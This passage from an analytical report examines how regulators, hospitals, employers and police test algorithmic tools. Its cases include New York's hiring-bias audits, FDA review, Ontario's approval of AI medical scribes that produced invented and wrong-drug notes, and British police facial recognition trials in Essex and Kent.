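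OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed all references to the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, but it kept the requirement that hiring methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. The change took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis, which expects it to have a limited effect on private employers.

### Pooled bias audits in New York City

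New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, but does not have to check whether the tool picks good workers. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

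The city's rules let auditors pool data from several employers. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. Once it has used the tool, it can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. Even then, its contribution may reveal little about how the tool performs for that employer.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
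|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers | 400 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.95 |
| One retailer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Pooled result | 420 of 1,100 | 460 of 1,100 | 0.91 |

The retailer could publish the pooled ratio of 0.91, which is above four fifths, even though its own software passed women at half the rate of men. Pooling is useful when each employer has too few applicants for a reliable result. But the auditor could publish the pooled ratio and also give each large contributor its own result, which would take little extra work once the data was in one place.

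The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Department staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about AI hiring tools to the city's helpline, and operators failed to direct three quarters of them to the department.

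Relying on complaints was always likely to fail here, because a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision and would need to know other applicants' results to suspect bias.

### What the FDA reviews and what it leaves to the hospital

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before they are sold. Banking and hiring software needs no such review. But the FDA reviews a product for its intended use, not for a particular hospital. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The hospitals in the manufacturer's tests need not resemble the buyer's.

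A 2016 law exempts from FDA review certain software tools that support a clinician's decision, if the clinician can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the law for some software that gives a single recommendation, where only one option makes clinical sense. The exemption spares developers of simple tools a slow process, but a hospital may then be the first organisation outside the company to check the product. Epic released its first sepsis model without FDA review.

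The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes when it authorises a device. The manufacturer can then update the software within that plan without applying again. A hospital that tested the old version may receive a new one that neither the hospital nor the FDA has examined separately.

No general federal rule requires a hospital to measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients before use. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they have to notice the connection first. A 2024 civil rights rule also requires hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital could do that by reading a list of inputs, without counting any errors.

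### Voluntary guidance and disclosure for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, and whether it can be validated on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. They also advise hospitals to monitor the tool after launch, more closely if it poses more risk, and encourage them to report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

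This is close to a local accuracy test, but it is voluntary and sets no sample size or acceptable error rate. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification. The guidance could still influence hospitals, which depend on accreditation and pay attention to what the Joint Commission recommends. A patient's lawyer could also cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

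Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, its training data and how well it performed in testing. The main disclosure duty does not cover a tool that the hospital buys separately from another company, even if it runs inside the record software.

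One of the 31 items is the tool's validity in local data, but the developer may state that this information is not available. The same applies to results from external data. A hospital could therefore receive a fully compliant disclosure that leaves the most useful figures blank. A blank can still help a buyer, because it is harder to overlook than a figure nobody mentioned.

In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Developers had complained about the burden, and a form that few clinicians read does little for patients. But a hospital's technical staff may need the form's information to plan a test, so the hospital would be wise to ask for it in the contract instead of relying on the rule.

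### A warning in place of a test

A court can also deal with an untested tool by limiting how people use it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Eric Loomis received six years in prison after pleading guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The report to the judge included high COMPAS risk scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company kept secret how it calculated them.

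The court upheld the sentence but restricted later use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score can't be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely serve a sentence in the community. Reports that include the scores must carry a written warning. COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, and the warning had to state that "no cross-validation study for a Wisconsin population has yet been completed". It also had to mention the secrecy, the reliance on group data and concerns about racial bias.

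The warning is accurate, but a judge can do little with it. If a score puts a defendant in the high-risk group, the judge needs to know what share of that group in Wisconsin goes on to reoffend. The warning would be the same whether that share was 70 per cent or 35 per cent. The court did not require the state to find out before continuing to use the software. A bank in the same position would at least have had guidance to check the scores against its own outcomes.

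### Who pays, who inspects and what happens on failure

| Rule | Status | Who pays for the evidence | Who inspects | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance | Voluntary | Bank | Bank examiners | Action only for a legal breach or unsafe practice |
| Uniform Guidelines | Guidance on a binding law, with repeal proposed | Employer, or vendor if the study is borrowed | EEOC and courts | Possible back pay and changes to hiring |
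| Local Law 144 | Binding on employers | Employer or vendor | City department | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation |
| FDA review | Binding on manufacturers of covered devices | Manufacturer | FDA | No authorisation, or a recall |
| Joint Commission guidance | Voluntary | Hospital | Nobody specifically | None |
| HTI-1 disclosure | Binding from 2025, with removal proposed | Record software developer | Certification bodies and the health department | Possible loss of certification |
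| *Loomis* warning | Binding on Wisconsin courts | Nobody has to produce any | Appeal courts | Possible new sentencing |

Of the three sectors, banks have the weakest legal duty to test but often the strongest financial reason to do so. In the lending example, the model missed 38 defaults. At $5,000 each, those defaults would cost the bank $190,000, which could easily exceed the cost of checking 2,000 old loans. The bank has much less reason to look for good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects, because it never sees the lost profit and the applicants bear most of the harm.

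Employers likewise seldom learn about the good candidates their software rejects. Discrimination law gave them a reason to examine rejections that fell unevenly on different groups, but the federal government is now trying to weaken that law. In hospitals, patients bear most of the harm from a missed diagnosis. The FDA can order a dangerous device off the market, but only after someone notices and reports a pattern of harm.

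## Ontario's approved list of AI medical scribes

In Ontario, Canada, clinicians can buy AI scribes from a list of vendors that a public agency has approved. A scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (12 May 2026) describes how the products got onto the list.

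The Ministry of Health started the programme and paid for part of it. Supply Ontario, the province's central purchasing body, ran the selection. It consulted the ministry, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association that helps doctors use digital tools. Twenty vendors made the original list, which took effect in April 2025. Clinics can choose from the list or buy another product on their own.

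### How Supply Ontario scored the vendors

In the first stage, vendors declared that their own products met the mandatory requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Vendors that did so went on to a second stage, in which evaluators scored them out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
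| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor could therefore get zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still pass with 407 points. The average approved vendor would have passed without its 12 points for accuracy.

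Presence in Ontario, which included factors such as local partnerships and headquarters location, was worth almost eight times as many points as accuracy. OntarioMD's *June 2025 eTips Newsletter* (2025) told doctors that vendor location "was not a requirement". That was formally true, but a vendor with no points for local presence would have needed full marks on everything else, because local presence was worth 159 of the 530 points and the minimum score was 371.

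### A test with two recordings

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

The evaluators found at least one kind of error in the notes from each of the 20 approved vendors. Nine scribes added made-up information, including blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six of those missed them in both.

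The test was far too small to show that a scribe was reliable. By the zero-error formula used earlier for local tests, two perfect notes would leave an upper bound on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78 per cent. To bring the bound below 5 per cent, a scribe would need to produce 59 notes in a row without an error. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the recordings are a random sample of a clinic's future consultations.

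Bad luck is unlikely to explain why 12 vendors' scribes got a drug wrong, though it could explain a single error in two notes by one product. If each scribe had only a 1 in 20 chance of making that mistake, about one vendor would have made it. The recordings may have included a drug name that was unusually hard to catch, in which case the result would be a poor estimate of how often scribes get drugs wrong in general. It was still a good reason to test further before approving any vendor.

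Supply Ontario did not ask vendors to operate their scribes in front of the evaluators. Vendors signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes, but the Auditor General pointed out that they could have processed the recordings several times. If a scribe made a serious error in half its notes, a vendor that ran each of two recordings five times and picked the best results would have a 94 per cent chance of submitting two unedited notes free of serious errors. There is no evidence that any vendor did this.

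A larger test would not have taken much work for a province-wide programme. Running 60 recordings through 20 vendors' scribes would have produced 1,200 notes. At ten minutes per note, evaluators would have needed 200 hours to read them.

### Who could have thought someone else had tested

Supply Ontario selected the scribes without a test in a working clinic. It asked vendors for a description of how they controlled bias but not for test results, although a scribe may misinterpret a patient with an unfamiliar accent.

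OntarioMD assured doctors in *AI scribes* that the products "have met provincial requirements for clinical functions". In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025), OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, called the list "a curated selection" and said that primary care physicians had helped develop every criterion, "from documentation accuracy to workflow fit". In February, long after evaluators had found the errors, Supply Ontario's *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) promised a "safe, secure, and vetted tool".

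In December 2025 Supply Ontario published a table to help clinics compare 18 of the products. It gave all 18 a tick for accurately transcribing accents, slang and clinical acronyms. The table left out the accuracy scores and the evaluators' findings, so clinics could not tell from it which scribes had recorded the wrong drug.

Each party could plausibly have believed that another had dealt with accuracy. The last column of this table is an inference from their roles.

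| Party | What it did about accuracy | Whom it could have relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Health | Advised on the selection | Supply Ontario |
| Supply Ontario | Set the criteria and supplied two recordings | The medical evaluators, and doctors checking notes later |
| OntarioMD and Ontario Health | Judged the notes; OntarioMD told doctors to check them | Supply Ontario, which decided how much the results counted |
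| Vendors | Declared that they met the requirements and submitted notes | Doctors checking notes |
| Clinics | Chose a product and checked its notes | All the public bodies behind the list |

OntarioMD had also led a study of scribes with 150 primary care providers, which ended in June 2024. The results it highlights are about time saved, although a doctor might reasonably have taken the study as the missing test of accuracy in real clinics.

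Health Canada, which regulates medical devices, did not check the scribes' accuracy either. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) cites a meeting participant who noted that scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's device rules. In England, the health service told hospitals and clinicians in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest risk class, and manufacturers usually certify these devices themselves, so registration alone is also weak evidence of accuracy.

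### The replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for public procurement, said that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors arose while the province was testing products. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* quotes him as saying the software was "not actually in operational use with doctors". He also said that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, replied that her doctor had recently used an AI scribe during her appointment.

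As Crawford said, the evaluators found the errors in simulated consultations, so the audit does not show that any patient received the wrong drug. But the province approved all 20 vendors after that test, so the errors are evidence about products that clinics could then buy.

Officials also said they had received no reports of patient harm, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, by the law firm Gluckstein, which puts the number of physicians involved at about 5,000. This is some reassurance, since a scribe that often caused serious harm would probably have drawn complaints, but it is much weaker evidence about occasional harm. Someone would have to notice a mistake in an old note, connect it to the scribe and report it, and a patient whose record omits a history of depression may never see the note.

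Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected that the evaluators had tested 2024-era products and that newer ones are better. He also said that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review" (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). The 2024 error counts are a poor guide to scribes in late 2026. Improvement in the underlying models is a reason to repeat the test, because a clinic can't tell from the old results how much its own product has improved.

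Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. This is not a strong defence, because vendors met the mandatory criteria by declaring that they did. Supply Ontario accepted that future AI purchases should have minimum scores, but it said these would ensure an emphasis on "security and privacy controls" and did not mention accuracy. It agreed to require bias test results from vendors. It also accepted the recommendation to make live demonstrations mandatory, but promised only to "consider" using them.

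Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use scribes and study health technology, thought the press had paid too much attention to invented text. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they argue that the most significant finding was how heavily Supply Ontario relied on what vendors reported about themselves. They also cite a supporting investigation, Vescera's (2026) *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website*, which found that the website of one approved product, ADGScribe, carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist.

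### Whether a doctor's review can replace a test

A doctor's review is a better safeguard for scribes than for many other AI systems, because the doctor heard the conversation. A doctor who prescribed one drug has a good chance of noticing a different one in the note. Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, and the evaluators did not compare the scribes with doctors working from the same recordings. Physicians interviewed by Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, say scribes are accurate when a physician reviews their notes.

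The accuracy of the medical records depends on how often the scribe makes an error and how often the doctor catches it. If a scribe records the wrong drug in 5 of every 100 notes and the doctor catches nine in ten of these errors, one in every 200 notes will still have the wrong drug. If the doctor catches only half, it will be one in 40. When it selected the scribes, Supply Ontario did not measure either rate well enough to tell these cases apart.

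Some errors are also harder to catch than a wrong drug. In one test note, a scribe wrote that there were "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. A busy doctor could easily read past such a routine phrase, and a colleague who later opened the record might decide that the patient didn't need an examination. Missing details are even harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember them hours later without a prompt on the screen.

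Careful review also takes some of the time that scribes save. For a doctor who sees 100 patients a week, checking each note for two minutes takes three hours and 20 minutes. That is two-thirds of a five-hour weekly saving, unless the five hours already account for checking. As scribes improve, doctors may check less carefully because they will have read many correct notes in a row.

OntarioMD issued guidance telling doctors to check the notes, but Supply Ontario did not require the software to make doctors confirm that they had done so. In the December 2025 comparison table, 11 of the 18 products were ticked as adding notes to the patient's record "with no action needed". It is unclear whether doctors using those products must approve the notes first. The Auditor General recommended mandatory confirmation, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether it was feasible for future purchases.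 Confirmation would stop unread notes from reaching the record by accident, but a doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

Clinics could make doctors' review of drafts part of an accuracy test by counting the corrections. A clinic could compare 200 drafts with the final notes and see how often doctors changed a drug, removed an invented detail or added a missing fact. This would reveal only the errors that doctors caught, so a second reviewer would need to check a sample against the recordings. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the official page for the list, says scribes should destroy their notes once the clinician has reviewed and uploaded the final version. That protects patients' privacy, but a clinic would have to count corrections before the drafts are destroyed or get permission to keep a sample.

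Paul Forman, a family physician in Markham, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that scribes have "tremendous value" but that responsibility ultimately rests with the physician. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, runs a separate national portal for choosing scribes, and the portal's terms also place all the risk of choosing and using a product on the user. A doctor can correct a note but is badly placed to compare error rates across scribes, which Supply Ontario could have done for everyone.

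### The identity-verification service

The same audit covers the Document Verification Service. The vendor is Interac, a Canadian payments company, whose own testers had admitted that their test of the system was inadequate. The service will let people in Ontario prove their identity online before they use government services. They take a live video of themselves smiling or moving their face, and the system uses face recognition to check who they are.

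The province's AI rules require ministries to choose systems tested on representative data. In a November 2022 report, the vendor's testers called their group of 214 people "too small" and not diverse enough to represent the Canadian population. A second report, from February 2023, covered the part of the system that detects attempts to fool it. That test included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

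A group that made up 5 per cent of the 214 would have had about 11 members. Even if the system had accepted all 11, its true rejection rate for that group could be as high as 24 per cent. People it wrongly rejects could face delays in getting services, which may eventually include social assistance.

The ministry responsible for the service did not challenge these gaps. When the auditors finished in November 2025, it had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch. The ministry already had the warning in writing, so better disclosure by the vendor would not have helped.

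The ministry accepted the auditors' recommendation to validate vendors' test results. It said it had since adopted a phased launch with testing by diverse users, and that people would have alternatives such as going in person. The auditors have not yet verified these steps, but they are useful, and an in-person option limits the harm from a wrong rejection. The ministry also said it was basing AI systems on approved data sources, which may make a chatbot more reliable but does little to show how often a face recognition system wrongly rejects people.

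### Changes since May 2026

Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply in January, before the auditors published their findings. The list has grown to 29 vendors, including all 18 from the December comparison table. Supply Ontario's published criteria still call for high-quality notes and the ability to process diverse accents, but they do not mention a maximum error rate, a live demonstration or mandatory confirmation by the doctor. It is unclear whether the 11 new vendors faced a harder accuracy test than the original 20.

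Supply Ontario says its contracts now require vendors to provide an independent security report every year. These reports cover how a vendor protects data, not how often its scribe records the wrong drug. In June, OntarioMD (2026) launched privacy and security training that covers AI.

Canada Health Infoway's national programme has shown that live demonstrations are practical. It offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free scribe licence for a year, and an outside advisory group helped test the vendors and watched them demonstrate their products. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that about 90 per cent of clinicians in an independent evaluation found the tool valuable. That finding is useful for deciding whether to pay for scribes, but it doesn't measure how many errors they make. The programme covers about 1.2 million appointments a month, so if one note in 1,000 kept a serious error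 after review, 1,200 such notes would enter patients' records every month.

*Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) goes further than the auditors. It urges patients to refuse consent and rejects the idea that clinical review guarantees accuracy. By contrast, participants at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting generally thought Canada was in more danger of investing too little in health AI than of adopting it too widely, provided safeguards keep pace. They agreed that human review remains necessary.

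The auditor general's office will check progress after two years and again after five. Before then, Supply Ontario is due to lead the much larger purchase of a single electronic record system for primary care across the province. Raza and Spithoff want Supply Ontario to require independent verification before that purchasing process begins.

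## Police facial recognition in Britain

In 2020 the Court of Appeal for England and Wales ruled that a police force must find out for itself whether its face recognition software might be biased by race or sex, even if the vendor keeps its training data secret. Scientists have since tested the software that Essex Police uses and that behind a national police database. In both cases the police then had to decide what to do about differences between groups, and the ruling gave them little guidance.

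### The Bridges ruling

Edward Bridges sued South Wales Police over live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. He argued that the force had never checked whether the software, NEC's NeoFace Watch, was biased, though he did not claim that it was. The Equality Act requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had not done all it reasonably could to meet this duty.

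An NEC manager had told the court that the company trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnicities. The exact make-up of the training data was commercially sensitive. The judges said this secrecy "may be understandable", but the force could not delegate its duty to the vendor. They said it should have checked the software for bias, either directly or through independent verification.

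The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. White people accounted for 98.5 per cent of the false alerts, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias. The judges objected that he didn't know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. If 99.5 per cent of the crowd had been white, for example, everyone else would have been about three times as likely as white people to trigger a false alert. The force deleted the other faces to protect privacy, so it could not have calculated these rates from its own records.

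It was also not enough that officers checked each alert before stopping anyone. People also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and the officers' checks did not show whether the software was biased. Calling the deployments a trial did not excuse the force either. The judges thought it might be even more important to gather this information before or during a trial.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, read the case as deciding whether the government or the person affected must test for discrimination. The court put that burden on the government but set no sample size or maximum difference between groups. The duty concerns how a force makes its decision, so a force that has properly considered the evidence can decide how much weight to give it.

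South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then had NEC's software tested by the UK's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (2023). The laboratory has since reused the images and video from that work to test other vendors' products.

### What Essex took from its supplier

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024. The force bought the software, made by the Israeli company Corsight, through an integrator, Digital Barriers. *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and Jennings, 2026) sets out the force's evidence on bias. The table compares the force's reading of its early evidence with what that evidence could support.

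| Evidence | What Essex took from it | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| NIST figures from 2022, given by the supplier | Corsight had the smallest gap between groups of any algorithm tested | At most, how often a 2022 algorithm confused pairs of faces at NIST's threshold |
| US Department of Homeland Security trial in 2022, also given by the supplier | The software identified 99.8 per cent of people, and over 99.3 per cent in every skin tone group | Performance with that trial's cameras and volunteers |
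| Laboratory test of NEC's software, cited in an earlier version | False alerts would be equitable at a threshold of 0.6 or above | Nothing about Corsight's software |
| The force's own two-day test in July 2024 | No false alerts at a threshold of 45 | That the system worked on the officers who took part |
| Certificate for the ISO 42001 standard, 2025 | Reassurance about the supplier's practices | How the company manages AI, not its error rates |

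Critics had attacked an earlier version of the assessment in May 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, NIST had no information to support the accuracy figures Corsight cited or its claim to have essentially the least biased algorithm. The 2026 version names the algorithm and gives a false match rate for each of four groups.

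Even if those rates are right, they are weak evidence of how the software performs on a street in Essex. The highest rate, 0.0011 for Black women, was more than twice the lowest, 0.0005 for white women, but the force subtracted one from the other and described the difference as 6 in 10,000. The rates also apply to a single comparison between two faces. At 1 in 1,000 per comparison, a passer-by compared with 2,000 watchlist photographs would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons were independent. Essex must therefore have been using a much stricter threshold than the one used to produce the figures.

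Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that the earlier version's threshold of 0.6 came from the test of NEC's software. Each algorithm has its own scoring scale, so scores of 0.6 from NEC and Corsight aren't equivalent. In any case, Essex was using a threshold of 55, equivalent to 0.55.

Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy campaign group, accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system it "had not even tested". The second accusation is slightly overstated, because the force did test the system in July 2024, with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. But the force did not say how many officers took part or how many matches the system missed, so the test is very weak evidence that the system treats groups equally.

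By February 2026 the force had scanned about 2.6 million faces and recorded 350 correct alerts, four false ones and 120 arrests. About 99 per cent of the alerts were correct, but the records don't count the people on the watchlist whom the system missed.

After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, staff replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The system picked out four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, though staff could not be certain. The live system had correctly identified four people that day, so it had probably missed at least half of the people on the watchlist who passed the cameras. The force concluded that there were "no issues with the software".

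### Two tests that disagreed

University of Cambridge researchers later ran an operational test of the system for the force, sending actors past police vans during a live deployment in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory ran a technology evaluation, feeding stored video to the software. The Cambridge results below come from the Essex assessment, Biometric Update, and Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The other results come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

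| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video from London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people's sensitivity compared with white people's | About 10 points higher | 3 points higher |
| Was the difference by ethnicity statistically significant? | Yes | No |
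| People falsely matched | Six, of whom four were Black | Three at threshold 55, of whom two were Black and one Asian |

The Cambridge team also found that the system identified men more often than women. At the laboratory, the identification rate was 2 points higher for men, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The laboratory tested the software in much easier conditions. The filming days were sunny, and the organisers told people not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. Each person's watchlist photograph was a well-lit, front-facing portrait taken the same day, whereas a real watchlist may contain pictures that are several years old or cropped from family snapshots. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 89 and 51 per cent. When a system recognises nearly everyone, its recognition rates also can't differ as much between groups.

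The 3-point difference could also be due to chance. The laboratory recorded almost 4,000 walks past the cameras but averaged the results for each person first, which is sensible because one person's walks tend to have similar results. That left 111 Black and 168 white people to compare. With a group that size, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the true figure could range from white people doing 1 point better to Black people doing 7 points better. The test therefore did not establish whether the system performs differently for the two groups.

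Location also complicated the comparison between groups. Sensitivity ranged from 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus, and more Black participants attended on the Piccadilly Circus day than on the others. The laboratory acknowledged that this contributed to the differences it saw between groups, so part of its 3-point gap may have come from the location rather than people's faces.

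At threshold 55, the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts, from three people, which was too few to compare groups, even though the watchlist held 180,000 photographs, about 90 times as many as a typical Essex one. Lower thresholds produced more false alerts and a clear difference between groups. At 50, ten people had false alerts, none of them white. At 40, the system falsely matched Black women on 10 per cent of their walks and white women on 0.2 per cent.

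The laboratory called the software "equitable" at 55 because the differences there were not statistically significant. Under this rule, a smaller test makes software more likely to pass because it finds fewer significant differences. A stronger rule would require evidence that any gap is no larger than an agreed size.

The evidence on false alerts is less reassuring than Essex Police concluded. The force wrote in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. But Wilding and Booth report that the Cambridge researchers thought it "unlikely to be due to chance alone" that four of the six people misidentified were Black, when only a quarter of the actors were. If every actor had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would have been Black about 4 per cent of the time. Six people are too few to be conclusive,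 and some of the errors may have occurred at thresholds the force does not use.

The difference in sensitivity raises another kind of fairness problem. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. White offenders would then escape more often, and the system would be less likely to find a missing white child, even if everyone on the list is there for a reason, as the force can reply.

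### The pause and the return

The Southend error came from a thumbnail photograph, and Corsight changed the software to reject such images. But on 18 August 2025 the system accepted another tiny image and produced a false match. Five days later it produced a second false match, with a score just above the threshold. On 26 August it wrongly matched a passer-by to a side-on picture of a missing child. That match scored 75, so raising the threshold a little would not have prevented it. In the laboratory's test, which used front-facing portraits, no false alert had scored above 61.

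The force stopped using the system that day and has given two explanations. Ashby and colleagues link the pause to the false alerts, but also list it among the responses to the Cambridge study. The May 2026 account mentions only the study. Both may have contributed, but it matters which came first, because discovering errors by stopping the wrong people does more harm than discovering them in a test.

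The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited Essex Police in November 2025, when the system was already off. It published the audit in March 2026 and, according to Biometric Update, found a "reasonable" level of assurance that the force was complying with data protection law. This finding concerns governance and does not include an error rate. The ICO said in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias that comes from the watchlist.

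Essex also consulted an independent committee that advises the county's public services on data ethics. In ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the committee advised the force not to ignore either test, to ask both research teams together why they disagreed, and to plan regular tests suited to Essex's own population. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations, but its published account doesn't include a joint explanation from the two teams.

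Instead, it describes advice from Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, who saw no good reason to change the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 51 would raise sensitivity by 1.7 percentage points and the false alert rate by 0.23 points. The false alert figure appears to assume the laboratory's huge watchlist. With a watchlist of 2,000 photographs, the lower threshold would add about one false alert for every 39,000 passers-by, or roughly one per deployment. It would find one more person on the watchlist about every 11 deployments, so Taylor's advice still holds on the laboratory's numbers.

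Essex Police's decision to keep the threshold at 55 looks less well supported by the Cambridge results. In that test, the system missed half the people it was meant to find, and the researchers thought the force could safely lower the threshold.

Corsight told the force it had adjusted the algorithm to reduce the difference between groups. The force also raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels and required larger faces in watchlist photographs. These changes address faults that had occurred. But the force is again relying on its vendor for the claim that the new algorithm is fairer, and Essex has cited no independent test that compares it with the old one.

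Essex Police resumed using Corsight AI's live facial recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports, from a company announcement, that the system then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. By the 3/n rule for tests with no errors, the true false-match rate could be as high as about 1 in 118,000, which is still very low. The announcement does not give the number of people the system missed.

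### What Kent reused

Kent Police planned to adopt the same system and based its own assessment on Essex's. The June 2026 version of *Equality impact assessment* (Ashby, Housego and colleagues, 2026) states that Kent will use Essex's "testing evidence" along with its policies and safeguards. Relying on an independent test makes sense, because Kent doesn't need to repeat a test with 188 actors to learn the same facts about the same software. The *Bridges* ruling requires reasonable steps, and carefully reading a neighbouring force's study could be one of them.

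Kent seems to have copied an old draft, however:

| Kent's assessment, June 2026 | What Essex's evidence already showed |
|---|---|
| One false alert "since inception" | Four by February 2026 |
| Laboratory test of Corsight's software "ongoing" | Published in March 2026 |
| Interim Cambridge results support the threshold of 0.55 | The final report found differences by ethnicity and sex |
| Laboratory found equitable results at 0.6 and above | That wording came from the test of NEC's software |

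Kent's form gives the date of most consultations as "TBC" (to be confirmed), but it already contains the replies. One entry records that an ethics committee "felt it was in the public interest" to use the technology in Kent. Essex's assessment has the same sentence about Essex.

Essex officers had themselves warned the ethics committee that fully replicating other forces' trials might not be suitable, because populations differ between counties. Kent's chief officer, Simon Wilson, was one of the two presenters at that meeting. Essex had borrowed from another force too, since the cover of Lloyd's *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* gives the force's name as "South Wales Police (EP)".

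Shared paperwork will matter more as the technology spreads. In January 2026 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, announced plans to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50. Each force that adopts the technology will have its own equality duty, and relying on another force's documents will be the easiest way to appear to meet it.

### The Police National Database

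Police use face recognition far more widely to search for suspects after a crime. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and software made by the German company Cognitec looks for similar faces among some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photographs of the same 401 people and a database of about 180,000 images. When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Searches for someone who isn't in the database are the harder problem. Without a threshold, the software always returns the most similar strangers. With a threshold, it should return nobody, and anyone it does return is a false match.

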